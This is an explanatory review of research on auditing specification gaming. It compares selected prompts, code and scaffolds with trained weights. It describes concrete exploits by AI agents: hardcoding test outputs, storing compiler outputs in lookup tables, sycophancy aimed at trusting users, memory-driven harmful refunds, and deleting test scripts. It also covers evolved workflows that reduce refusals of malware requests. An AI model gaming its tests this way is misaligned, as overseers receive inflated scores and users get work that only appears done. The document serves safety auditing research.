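# Auditing selected code, prompts and scaffolds versus trained weights for specification gaming

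## What selection and training keep, and what an audit looks for

Specification gaming, or gaming for short, is behaviour that scores well on the stated measure of a task without doing what the measure was meant to capture. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 cases from research on artificial agents. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down. Much of the later literature calls the same thing reward hacking or objective hacking. An exploit is a specific way of gaming a particular evaluator. The evaluator is whatever produces the score: a set of tests, a scoring program, or another model acting as judge.

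Hardcoding the expected test outputs is one of the plainest examples of specification gaming. Suppose a task asks for a program that returns the nth prime number, and the tests use n = 5, 10 and 20. A three-line program that returns 11, 29 and 71 for those inputs passes every test but cannot find any other prime.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents the opportunity to do this. Each agent ran a model from 2025 and worked in a folder containing the problem, a solution template, the test script and a file of test cases, all of which it could open and edit. On 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex hardcoded test cases 0.7% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Code 2.1% and Google's Gemini CLI never. On nine other problems, where the tests were faulty or rejected some valid answers, the rates were 44%, 33% and 22% respectively. Claude Code also often submitted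 programs that solved small inputs properly but returned a fixed guess for large ones. Gabor and colleagues classed these as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking.

Some AI systems improve using such a score. One approach leaves the underlying language model unchanged and searches for prompts, code or scaffolds that score well. A scaffold, or harness, is the program around a language model that prompts it, gives it tools and handles its outputs. The other approach trains the model, changing its weights, the billions of numbers from which it computes its output. Both approaches can preserve an exploit. Because a search keeps text that people can read, one might expect gaming to be easier to catch there, but nobody appears to have tested this in a full side-by-side experiment.

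### A selection loop

A selection loop works on an archive, a stored population of earlier agents, programs or prompts that may begin with a single member. In each round, the loop picks a parent from the archive, and a frozen model, a language model whose weights stay fixed throughout the search, proposes a change to the parent to produce a child. The evaluator scores the child, and a rule then keeps it in the archive or drops it. Each recorded change from parent to child is a modification, and the chain of parents from an archived agent back to the first is its lineage.

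*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) runs this loop on prompts, the standing instructions a language model receives with each task. The program finds the candidates with the best score on each item in a validation set, removes those that another candidate dominates, and draws a parent at random from the rest, favoring candidates that lead on more items. It runs the parent on a small batch of tasks. A language model then receives the parent's prompt, the record of the run, the scores and any written feedback, such as compiler errors, and drafts a revised prompt. The program tests this child on the same batch. If the child beats its parent's average, the program adds it to the archive with a record of its ancestry and scores it on the whole validation set. Otherwise, the program discards it. When the budget of runs is used up, the program returns the candidate with the best validation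 average. Other loops use different criteria for keeping children. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which searches over coding agents, a child stays if it can still edit code, and its score affects only its odds of becoming a parent.

None of the four steps distinguishes a real gain from a gamed one. Suppose the feedback in the prime-number task included the three failed tests. The frozen model might add the answers for 5, 10 and 20 to the prompt. The child would then beat its parent, enter the archive and become a likely parent itself, and its descendants would inherit the answers until a later modification removed them. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which one inflated score dominates the choice of parents and the exploit spreads through the population.

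### Gradient training

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, sets out the other route in enough detail to follow. At each step of training its model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company took 32 questions and had the model write 16 answers to each, 512 in all. Fixed rules scored the answers. For mathematics they compared the final result with the known one; for programming contests they ran the code against predefined test cases; and a further reward went to answers that laid out their reasoning in the required format. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compared each answer with the others to the same question:

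A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the answer's own reward and A is its "advantage". The update shifts the weights to make the model more likely to repeat an answer if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. A clipping rule and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep each update small. The company ran 10,400 such steps, using about 5.3 million scored answers.

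This formula uses only the reward, so a hardcoded answer that passes counts as much as a correct one. On hard questions, where few answers pass, each passing answer can count for more. If four of the 16 answers pass, with rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, each passing answer has an advantage of about 1.7. If only one passes, because it special-cased the tests, its advantage is nearly 4. The model has to see or guess the tests to special-case them, and agents that work inside a code repository often can. *Truthgate* (2026) points out that SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, scores an agent by running tests on the repository it leaves behind, which a gaming agent controls. Learned evaluators can also be exploited. DeepSeek-AI avoided neural reward models, which are networks trained to predict a score, for its reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during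 large-scale training.

### What there is to inspect

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into three parts: its assets (memory, skills, tools and context), its architecture (the scaffold and workflow) and its model weights. After each round of adaptation, the system either adopts the proposed version or keeps the old one. A selection loop with a frozen model changes only the assets and architecture, while GRPO changes only the weights. The kept artifact is whatever the run leaves for later use, and a good deal of other material surrounds it.

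| | Selection with a frozen model | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| Kept artifact | Prompt, code or scaffold, as text | Weights, as a very large file of numbers |
| Earlier versions | Ancestors in the archive | Checkpoints, if the developer saved them |
| A single change | Lines that differ between parent and child | A small numerical shift in many weights at once |
| Records of the run | Scores, feedback, logs of what each agent did | Sampled answers and their rewards, if the developer logged them |
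| Open to experiment | The agent on new tasks, with or without a given modification | The model on new tasks, and its internal activity |

Selection runs can leave thorough records. *Evo-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models improve scaffolds, keeps every run's tool calls, observations, scaffold snapshots and rule violations. Selection may also leave auditors fewer attempts to review than training does. In a comparison by Agrawal and colleagues, GRPO used 24,000 attempts at the tasks, and their prompt search used up to 35 times fewer.

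The right-hand column of the table also includes text, such as sampled answers and the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Auditors can therefore read training logs as well as prompts, but the two routes differ in what is used afterwards. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes weights as available but hard to interpret, and the added, removed and revised lines of a prompt as open to direct review.

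### Intended reward, measured reward and the gap

Wahi also supplies a compact notation. Let π be a policy, meaning a complete system that turns tasks into outputs, whether that is a trained model or a frozen model inside a scaffold. J(π) is the average reward it would earn if the evaluator captured exactly what the designers intended. Ĵ(π), read "J-hat", is the average reward the actual evaluator gives it. The gap is

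g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π).

Suppose an agent initially passes the tests on 55% of tasks but actually solves 50%. After a search, it passes 80% and solves 60%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 20, so the 25-point rise in its score overstates its real improvement of 10 points by 15.

A large gap between measured and intended reward does not necessarily mean gaming. If an evaluator adds the same bonus to every answer, the gap is as large as the bonus, but a search cannot exploit it because the ranking of answers does not change. Gaps on unrelated benchmarks with different units are also not comparable. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates a definition that Skalse and colleagues proposed in terms of ranking: a measured and an intended reward form a hackable pair, relative to a set of policies, if moving from some policy in the set to another raises the measured reward Ĵ and lowers the intended reward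 J. A pair can be hackable under this definition even if a particular search never finds such a move.

The evaluator produces Ĵ automatically, but not J. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports a search over scaffolds that scored 100 on every measure for 30 secure-coding tasks, where the original scaffold had a combined score of 46.7. Only inspection of the runs revealed that the code was not secure. Developers often estimate J with held-out tests, which the agent never sees, but these estimates are rough. In the experiment by Gabor and colleagues, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were reward hacking, three were fixed-guess partial solutions, and four were legitimate attempts that ran too slowly or missed an edge case. A positive gap is therefore a reason to investigate, but an audit still has to find the exploit.

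### How to score an audit

Judging whether an audit succeeded requires knowing the right answer, so experimenters usually plant an exploit in the artifact. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model to insert pairs of edits into recorded changes from real selection runs. Both edits in a pair sit at the same place in the code and appear to serve the same purpose, but only one breaks a rule, for instance by overwriting the recorded accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it. Experimenters can also make honest success impossible. ImpossibleBench, the source of *Truthgate*'s tasks, alters coding problems so that no legitimate program can pass, which means any pass is gaming.

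In a blind audit, the auditors do not know whether anything is wrong with the artifact, or what. Finding a hardcoded table is much easier for someone who has been told that the code contains one.

The detection rate is the share of gaming artifacts that the auditor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean artifacts that it flags. Neither rate means much without the other. When Wang and colleagues asked auditors to locate the planted edits, a small model they had trained for the task had a detection rate of 83.4%, and Claude Opus 5 had one of 84.2%. But the small model's false-alarm rate was 81.2%, compared with 9.4% for Claude Opus 5. Even a 9.4% false-alarm rate can be a burden when gaming is rare. If ten of 1,000 artifacts are gaming, an auditor with Claude Opus 5's rates would flag about eight of the ten and 93 clean ones.

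Both rates depend on how suspicious an auditor must be before raising a flag. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that the auditor rates a random gaming artifact as more suspicious than a random clean one. Suppose an auditor rates three gaming artifacts 9, 6 and 3 out of ten, and three clean ones 5, 2 and 1. The gaming artifact has the higher rating in eight of the nine possible gaming-clean pairs, all except the 3 and the 5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An auditor who guesses scores 0.5 on average, and one who rates every gaming artifact above every clean one scores 1.

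### The claim in four premises

The expectation that gaming is easier to detect in selected text than in trained weights rests on four premises.

1. **The exploit is in the kept artifact.** The line with the answers for 5, 10 and 20 has to be in the prompt, code or scaffold that the search kept. A selected agent also contains a frozen model, whose weights are no easier to read than any others, and it runs against an evaluator that may have faults of its own.

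2. **The text of the artifact shows what it does.** Wahi separates reading a prompt from predicting its effect: a one-line instruction can change behaviour a great deal, and a long addition may change almost nothing. The premise is that a reader can get from the words to the behaviour.

3. **A reviewer will recognise it as an exploit.** This takes knowledge of what the designers wanted, and a settled view of what counts. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any edit to the test file as reward hacking, even where the submitted program turns out to be correct. Gabor and colleagues saw Gemini delete the test script after its correct solutions had passed, and did not count that.

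4. **Auditors of weights do worse with equal effort.** The other premises could all be true while auditors of trained models, with their own tools, did just as well. Equal effort might mean the same hours, the same money or the same access to the system, and the answer could depend on which.

Advocates of archives also claim that a recorded lineage shows where an exploit came from. Zhang and colleagues, for example, list among their safeguards that the archive provides "a traceable lineage of modifications for review". Whether this claim is true does not depend on the four premises. A reviewer may spot a hardcoded table at once without knowing which modification introduced it. A reviewer may also use the lineage to find the modification at which the score jumped, but be unable to say what that modification does.

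## Where an exploit sits: prompt, scaffold, model or evaluator

The first premise holds only if the exploit is in the text that the search kept, and not in the frozen model or the evaluator. In the prime-number task, the prompt might contain the answers for 5, 10 and 20. Or it might only advise checking every answer against the tests, which leads this particular model to hardcode. The model might hardcode under any prompt. Or the tests might be so loose that an incomplete program passes them without hardcoding anything. An auditor who read the prompt would find the answers and might question the advice, but could not tell from the prompt that the model hardcodes regardless or that the tests are too loose.

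### Exploits in plain view

A scaffold search sometimes leaves the exploit in readable code. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran three scaffold-search programs on benchmarks of mathematics, programming, creativity and household planning. On ALFWorld, a simulated home in which an agent finds and moves objects, one search gave its smallest model a 503-line scaffold that completed every task in the search set without calling the model. The code contained a table of the usual locations of 47 kinds of object, and fixed procedures for heating, cooling and cleaning them.

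All three programs also found the same flaw in LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved, and the option making this statement was the right answer every time. One program wrote a string-matching rule into the code, a second made the option the default in a file of advice, and a third told the model to pick it without solving the problem. Held-out tests would not have revealed this, because the held-out questions had the same flaw. With one small model, the evolved scaffold correctly answered all 53 questions that had such an option, but only 22 of the other 71.

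When a shortcut is in the text, an auditor can delete it and measure how much it raised the score. Ding and colleagues had an AI agent disable each shortcut it found with the smallest possible edit, while a human checked its proposals, and then scored the scaffold again. In the 21 settings where the search had significantly raised the score, the shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average. Another 14% came from extra computation, which the original scaffold could have used just as well. The 54% is a minimum because the agent could remove only shortcuts that it recognised and could separate from the rest of the scaffold. On SWE-bench, it found something to remove in only one of five such settings. The other four gains may have been legitimate, or the agent may have missed a shortcut, or the fault may have been outside the text.

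### Harmless text that sets off a habit

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that store records of past tasks and consult them on new ones. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time repeated whatever had scored well before, harming the user or the business, but no model did this without the memories. One agent offered refunds that nobody had asked for, and another reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

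Because the experimenters wrote these histories by hand, the result shows that such memories can cause gaming, but not how often a real agent accumulates them. A smaller simulation let the memory accumulate on its own over 100 rounds of customer service. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. According to its logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. An auditor reading that memory would find an ordinary service record with a happy customer. *TAME* (2026) describes how, in general, a memory that keeps whatever succeeded gradually fills with strategies that score well but cannot be trusted, and the agent retrieves them more and more often.

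Workflow steps can have the same kind of effect. Shao and colleagues used the search program AFlow to improve an agent's workflow on programming problems. The best version made three independent attempts and chose among them. On a separate set of requests for malicious code, the agent refused 36.3% of the time with the original workflow and 5.6% with the new one. This was partly because the choosing step favoured more detailed answers, which were often more harmful. This is a safety failure rather than gaming, but nothing in the new workflow refers to malware, and a reviewer would probably have approved it.

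A larger safety experiment also separates the effect of a text's content from the effect of adding any text. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, gave five models written procedures for harmless tasks and then sent them harmful requests. The models took unsafe actions in 53.4% of runs with procedures that matched the request, 43.4% with procedures drawn at random, and 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length. When the researchers improved the procedures over 100 rounds, selecting only for success on harmless tasks, the rate of unsafe actions rose by a further 4.9 percentage points on average.

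### Models that game unprompted

Some models game tasks without such a cue. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents data-modelling tasks with an optional shortcut. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. The instructions were only to get a good score. AI judges classified 60.2% of these runs as gaming, and a rule against such shortcuts lowered the rate only to 54.0%. Nobody had evolved a prompt or scaffold for these agents, so the cause could not be in selected text. An agent produced by a prompt search on such a model can therefore game its task even if the search did not cause the gaming.

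The exploit may later end up in the text anyway. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a hidden copy of the solution that they could access. Two of the five models never used the copy. The other three often needed several games to discover it, but once they had cheated, they almost always cheated again. By then an auditor could have read a record of the cheating in the memory, but an audit before the first game would have found nothing.

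### The swap test

An experimenter can separate the text's contribution to gaming from the model's by swapping each while holding the other fixed. This means running both the seed scaffold, where the search began, and the evolved scaffold with the original frozen model and with a substitute, then measuring gaming on the same tasks in all four combinations. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Model A, used in the search | Model B, the substitute |
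|---|---|---|
| Seed scaffold | 10% | 2% |
| Evolved scaffold | 60% | 8% |

With model A, gaming rises by 50 points even though the model has not changed, so the search must have kept something in the scaffold that increases gaming. But the same scaffold adds only 6 points with model B. A table of hardcoded answers would work with either model and should have pushed B close to 60% as well. More likely, the evolved text triggers a tendency that A has and B mostly lacks. Model A also games more than B with the seed scaffold, before any search.

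Several other explanations would fit the same four numbers. Model B may try the exploit and fail, so the experimenter should count attempts as well as successes. The models also look much more alike when the increase is measured as a ratio, since gaming rises sixfold with A and fourfold with B. With 50 runs per cell, B's figures would be one run and four runs, a difference that chance could easily produce. All four cells also use the same evaluator, so a hole in it would affect every number without showing up as a difference. Adding a condition with neutral text of the same length, as in the experiment by Zhang, Shen and colleagues, would show whether the content matters. Deleting the suspect lines and rerunning model A would show whether those lines are necessary.

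Parts of this test have already been run. *TTHE* (2026) took a scaffold that a DeepSeek model had evolved for database questions and ran it unchanged on two other models. Accuracy rose from 32% to 56% for one and from 36% to 68% for the other, so evolved text can work well on models other than the one it evolved with, at least for honest performance. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad and colleagues moved GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from their makers' scaffolds to a shared one. Gaming rose by 4.7 points for GPT-5.4 and fell by 4.2 for Sonnet, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. But neither scaffold came from a search against those tasks, so the result is only weak evidence about evolved scaffolds. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which compares scaffolds across several models, found much larger effects on some safety measures. For example, answers were truthful 83.5% of the time with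 direct prompting but 64.2% with a scaffold that splits up a task and merges the results.

The closest thing to a swap test on gaming is a follow-up to the memory experiment. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, ran 11 newer models on 40 cases of this kind, with and without the memories. Averaged over the four areas, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers rose from 10% to 62.5% with the memories, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed at zero throughout. Both models received the same designed histories, so an auditor could not have told from the histories alone which agent would misuse them.

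Changing the text did not reliably undo the effect either. When Liu and colleagues added a warning to the prompt, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 100% to zero in the sales cases but stayed at 100% in customer service. Two other models did worse in sales with the warning than without it. With so few cases in each area, small changes mean little, but the contrast between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too large to dismiss.

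### Search strategies and loose tests

The selection rule may also be a source of gaming, since it determines which exploits survive. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) varied this rule on 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can see tests of individual features, while held-out tests combine those features in ways the written specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining, grouping and filtering one at a time, and a held-out test would use all three in a single query. The held-out pass rate stands in for the intended reward, so the paper measures gaming by the gap between that rate and the visible pass rate.

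The experiment compared three search strategies. AIDE builds a tree of programs and expands the most promising one. Linear keeps revising a single program and returns the last version, while Autoresearch also revises a single program but keeps the version with the best visible score. The gap between Claude Code's visible and held-out scores was roughly 43 to 48 points under all three. Across models, visible scores were nearly identical, but stronger models did better on the held-out tests and so had smaller gaps. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the search strategy matters less than the model's capability.

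This ranking has an exception. OpenAI's Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch, whereas OpenCode, which can run many models, had its largest with AIDE. The strategy can therefore matter a good deal for a given agent, even if no strategy is consistently worse.

In one AIDE search, on a task to build a C compiler, Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later version ran the test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. AIDE selected this version, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The exploit is in the selected code itself, so a reviewer who opened the file would see the table.

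But such deliberate exploits were rare in *SpecBench*. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. No line in it is an exploit, so a reviewer would have to notice that shared structure is missing. A larger program, a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones on the *SpecBench* compiler task. It did worse on the held-out tests mostly because it accepted invalid programs, and its developers had checked it against a standard suite of valid ones. This is gaming only in a loose sense, since the compiler did what it was tested on.

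An experimenter can check whether an evaluator is too loose by tightening it. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the original tests were much of the problem. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. Better tests helped where the agent could do the work but the original tests hadn't required it.

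### When selected outputs become training data

When a system both edits scaffolds and trains a model on the results, an exploit can sit in readable text and in weights. *Evo²* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model proposes changes to a scaffold and diagnoses the results, while a separate frozen model does the tasks. The proposing model is then trained on each change and its effect on the score. An auditor could still read a gaming edit in the tree of scaffolds, but the learned tendency to propose such edits would be in the proposing model's weights. If developers then used that model to improve a new scaffold, the same exploit could appear there without any earlier version of it in the new archive.

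Other systems discard the text after training. *Distill Skills into Weights, Not Prompts* (2026) trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that is given written advice, then runs the model without the advice. A small model scored 50.37 after this training, against 48.01 when the copy was given no advice. The advice improved the model's behaviour, but an auditor would not find it in the finished system.

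A few examples of gaming among the selected outputs may be enough to lead a model to learn an exploit in later training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers first trained models on about 15,600 worked answers, of which 1.2%, or fewer than 200, showed gaming. Models that had resisted the exploit then learned it during reinforcement learning, though Llama 3.1 8B's rate of gaming stayed near zero. Reviewers who sampled 100 of those answers at random would have found about one gaming example on average.

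Removing every bad example from the training data may not prevent gaming. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a LessWrong post by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, describes an experiment in which a model solved programming problems under a prompt that encouraged gaming. The researchers kept only the solutions that did not game and trained models on them without that prompt. GPT-4o gamed more afterwards. GPT-4.1, which had started at a high rate, gamed less, but every model they tried gamed more than it did after standard training. The training set had only 146 examples, and the researchers checked many of them by hand and removed two or three that the AI judge had missed. An auditor reading the stored programs would have found legitimate solutions. The accompanying reasoning held more of a clue, since half of it mentioned a test case and about a third stated an intention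 to pass the tests.

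## Reading optimized prompts compared with reading trained models

An auditor reading a prompt that contains an exploit can find it only if the wording reveals what the model will do. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, come closest to testing this directly. They gave the same flawed rewards to a prompt search and to reinforcement learning, and in all three environments the optimized prompts stated the exploit more often than the trained models' chains of thought did. However, the experiment leaves out most of what an auditor of weights could do.

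### Three flawed rewards

The first environment, Hinted MMLU, uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Half the questions include a hint that points to a wrong answer. The reward goes to the hinted answer when there is a hint and to the correct answer otherwise.

The prompt search used GEPA, described earlier, to evolve a single system prompt for a frozen model, the executor. A second model, the optimizer, drafted the revisions. In Hinted MMLU, the optimizer could infer from the scores that correct answers to hinted questions earn nothing, and add an instruction to follow any hint. Biddulph and Carroll expected such strategies to appear in the prompt in plain English.

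In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users bring the model incorrect or speculative ideas. Each user comes with "memories" of past conversations that show whether the user followed AI advice uncritically or tended to check it. The reward favours agreeing with the trusting users, so the model does best by working out who will believe it and encouraging only those users' delusions.

In Word Chain, the model must link words through common phrases, as in ROCK, ROLL, DICE ("rock and roll", "roll the dice"), and criticise its own links. A language model grades the chain and also reads the criticism. If the model describes a link as weak, the grader may reject it, so the model gets a higher reward by claiming that its work is correct.

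### What the prompts and the reasoning stated

Biddulph and Carroll compared prompted and trained models across a range of gaming rates. They checked whether the prompted models' system prompts described the exploit and whether the trained models' chains of thought mentioned it. A significant majority of the prompts that caused frequent gaming described the exploit, while models trained to game at similar rates mentioned it less consistently.

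One prompt from Targeted Sycophancy laid out the whole procedure. It told the model to search the memories for signs that the user consulted doctors or lawyers or checked facts, to debunk the suspicions of such a user, and to confirm those of a user who had acted on advice without review. The sample reply for a sceptical user said there was no scientific evidence, while the one for a trusting user called industrial surveillance "a documented reality". The trained models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they did not share the user's delusion, but they very rarely mentioned basing their answer on how trusting the user was. The prompted model also explained the strategy in its chain of thought, so an auditor could have found it stated clearly in both the prompt and the reasoning.

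The same prompt also contained rules about bold type, greetings and the number of paragraphs. Biddulph and Carroll developed an automatic method for removing instructions that do not contribute to the reward, and the shortened prompt consisted mostly of the rule for sorting users. This method would help an auditor decide which lines of a long prompt deserve attention, because it measures their effect on the reward.

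Most of the prompts that caused frequent gaming described it, but some did not. The researchers had also designed the rewards, so they knew which exploit to look for. Their result concerns whether the text states the exploit, and an auditor without that knowledge would also have to recognise it.

How often optimized prompts contain exploits may depend heavily on the optimizer. In *PrefPO* (2026), a language model judge found what the paper calls prompt hacking in 86% of the prompts from TextGrad, an older optimizer that revises prompts using written criticism. The rate was 37% for the paper's own method, which uses pairwise preferences, and 31% for a minimal variant. The judge voted three times on each prompt and was unanimous on 83% to 91% of them, depending on the method, so its verdicts are repeatable but could still be wrong.

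### Removing the exploit and what remained

Biddulph and Carroll also had a language model remove the parts of each prompt that described gaming, a step they call sanitizing. Afterwards the measured reward (Ĵ) generally fell, the intended reward (J) rose, and the model gamed less. The sanitized sycophancy prompt told the model only to point out the lack of scientific evidence, cite psychology or stress, and give professional-sounding advice. Finding an exploit in a trained model's chain of thought doesn't provide a comparable way to remove it.

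In a few cases, the sanitizing model deleted the main description of the exploit but left phrases that still caused some gaming. In Hinted MMLU, the hint was sometimes a fake Python grading script, and the line "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the model copy the script's answer more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support the user's beliefs with pseudoscience. Examples of gaming left in the prompt could have the same effect as an instruction to game.

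Biddulph and Carroll think a person could probably notice such phrases and consider whether they were exploits. That seems reasonable for one short prompt, where "Quantum" looks odd in advice to a distressed user. But an auditor would have to suspect the phrase and then run the model with and without it, because its effect isn't clear from the wording. Some search methods use a model's gradients to find random-looking strings that steer it, so a prompt can in principle be completely unreadable. Biddulph and Carroll never saw GEPA produce such a prompt, and do not expect it to unless someone trains the optimizer to write that way.

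### What the comparison leaves out

The experiment compares reading a prompt with reading a chain of thought, which is only part of the evidence about a trained model. An auditor could also ask the sycophantic model the same question twice, once with a trusting user's memories and once with a sceptic's, and compare the answers. This would expose the exploit even if the model wrote no reasoning. A full audit of the weights can also examine the model's internal activity. The result therefore supports reading prompts over monitoring reasoning, but it doesn't show whether reading prompts would work better than an audit that used all of this evidence.

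The choice of environments also favoured prompts. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately picked exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning, such as following a hint or flattering a user, which take no planning. Gaming a programming task usually does take planning, and they note that the chain of thought usually reveals it. The advantage of prompts could therefore be much smaller on the coding tasks that most scaffold searches use. Biddulph and Carroll expect optimized scaffolds to be as readable as prompts, but they tested only prompts.

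Reinforcement learning also reached a higher reward than any optimized prompt in two of the three environments. Comparing models with similar gaming rates controls for part of this difference, but it cannot show how readable the strategies that prompt optimization missed would have been. Some of them may be hard to put into words. If so, optimized prompts look clearer partly because the search never found the most obscure strategies.

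Biddulph and Carroll narrowed the difference in reward by showing GEPA sample answers from a model trained on the task. This helped even when they withheld the model's chain of thought. An auditor could use the same technique to turn some of a trained model's strategies into a readable prompt, though any strategies that failed to transfer would remain only in the weights.

Gaming that a model already does may never appear in the optimized prompt. In an early version of Word Chain, the instructions asked for an assessment of each phrase "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but even before any optimization the executor often skipped the self-criticism, so the optimizer had no need to recommend skipping it. The researchers fixed this by asking for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. A real auditor cannot rewrite the task to remove the problem, and would need something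 like the swap test to find it.

### Readable instructions with unexpected effects

An ordinary fault in a prompt can be as hard to see as an exploit. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, starting from GEPA's official seed prompt. The prompt required two fields, first the final answer and then the working. A language model writes its output in order, so it gave its answer before doing any reasoning. Asked about two bags of three apples each, it answered 8 and then wrote that 2 × 3 = 8.

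Seven rounds of optimization added sensible advice, such as verifying each calculation, but never changed the order of the fields. Accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%, whereas a well-formed seed prompt would have given about 85%. Neither of the two models that diagnosed the failures identified the field order as a cause. A person who understands how language models write could spot the fault, as Liu, Xia and colleagues did, but someone who judged the prompt by whether each instruction was sensible would probably approve it.

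*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines related methods that treat written criticism as if it were the gradient used in training. These methods often improve performance, but the gradient analogy does not accurately explain how they behave. An auditor should therefore be careful about assuming that an edit worked for the reason stated in the criticism.

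The order of fields mattered in a working system too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running prompt optimizers on contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. One of the prompts was for a judge model that rated 54 code directories. Four rounds of changes to the content of its instructions did not make it match the reference scores more often. Wahi then made the judge write its reasons before its score, without changing the scoring criteria, and exact matches rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. That is only five more directories, from single runs, and a model had produced most of the reference scores.

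The same work includes a more direct test of whether reading a patch is enough to judge it. One language model proposed patches to a prompt, and another, called the Teacher, read each patch and accepted or rejected it. The system then applied the accepted patches and reran the tasks. In about 50 rounds across ten sets of tasks, six approved patches lowered performance, including one that cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system was able to undo all six only because the score had fallen. This check also misses a patch that games the evaluator, because such a patch raises the score.

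A human reviewer caught one failure in an early prototype by reading the prompt. The optimizer had replaced a judge's entire scoring criteria with a placeholder, and the judge began producing text that the scoring program could not parse, so the program silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores were, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken prompt. The fault was visible in the prompt because a judge cannot score properly without criteria.

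### Why a limit on edits is not a limit on behaviour

If reading is unreliable, a developer might try to keep each change small. Wahi's system rejected any patch that edited more than two instructions or added more than one example. These caps limit how much text an auditor must read in each round, but a single edit can replace a large block, and small edits can add up over many rounds.

In the earlier-mentioned comparison of weights, selection and prompts, Wahi distinguishes limits on the artifact from limits on behaviour. A limit on behaviour comes with a mathematical guarantee:

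|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M √(d/2)

Here π₀ is the system before optimization, π is the system afterwards, and g is the gap between measured and intended reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, d, measures how far the outputs have moved. It is the average, over tasks and the new system's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. M is the width of the range that contains the evaluator's errors. If both rewards run from 0 to 1, each error lies between −1 and 1, so M is at most 2.

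The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which implies that no group of outputs can have gained or lost more than √(d/2) in total probability. The average error can therefore change by at most M√(d/2). For example, if d = 0.02 and M = 2, the gap can grow by at most 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

The number of edits does not determine d. Suppose one short added line makes a model always give an answer that it used to give 1% of the time. That answer is now 100 times as likely, so d is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6, and the bound is about 3. The gap can never change by more than 2, so the bound rules out nothing.

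Training has an advantage here because developers can limit d without reading the weights. They can penalize the model when its output probabilities drift from those of a reference model, as DeepSeek-AI did. A developer could also measure d for a prompt by comparing the model's output probabilities before and after an edit, but this may require access that companies hosting models do not provide.

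Even when d is known, it only limits how large the gap can become. Wahi gives an example with three possible outputs, all worthless and equally likely at first, where the evaluator mistakenly rewards the second. One change raises the probability of the first output to 70%, which makes the rewarded output less likely and gives a d of 0.280. Another raises the probability of the rewarded output to 40%, with a d of only 0.013. The second change increases gaming even though, measured by d, it moves behaviour about 20 times less than the first.

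### A score raised by vocabulary

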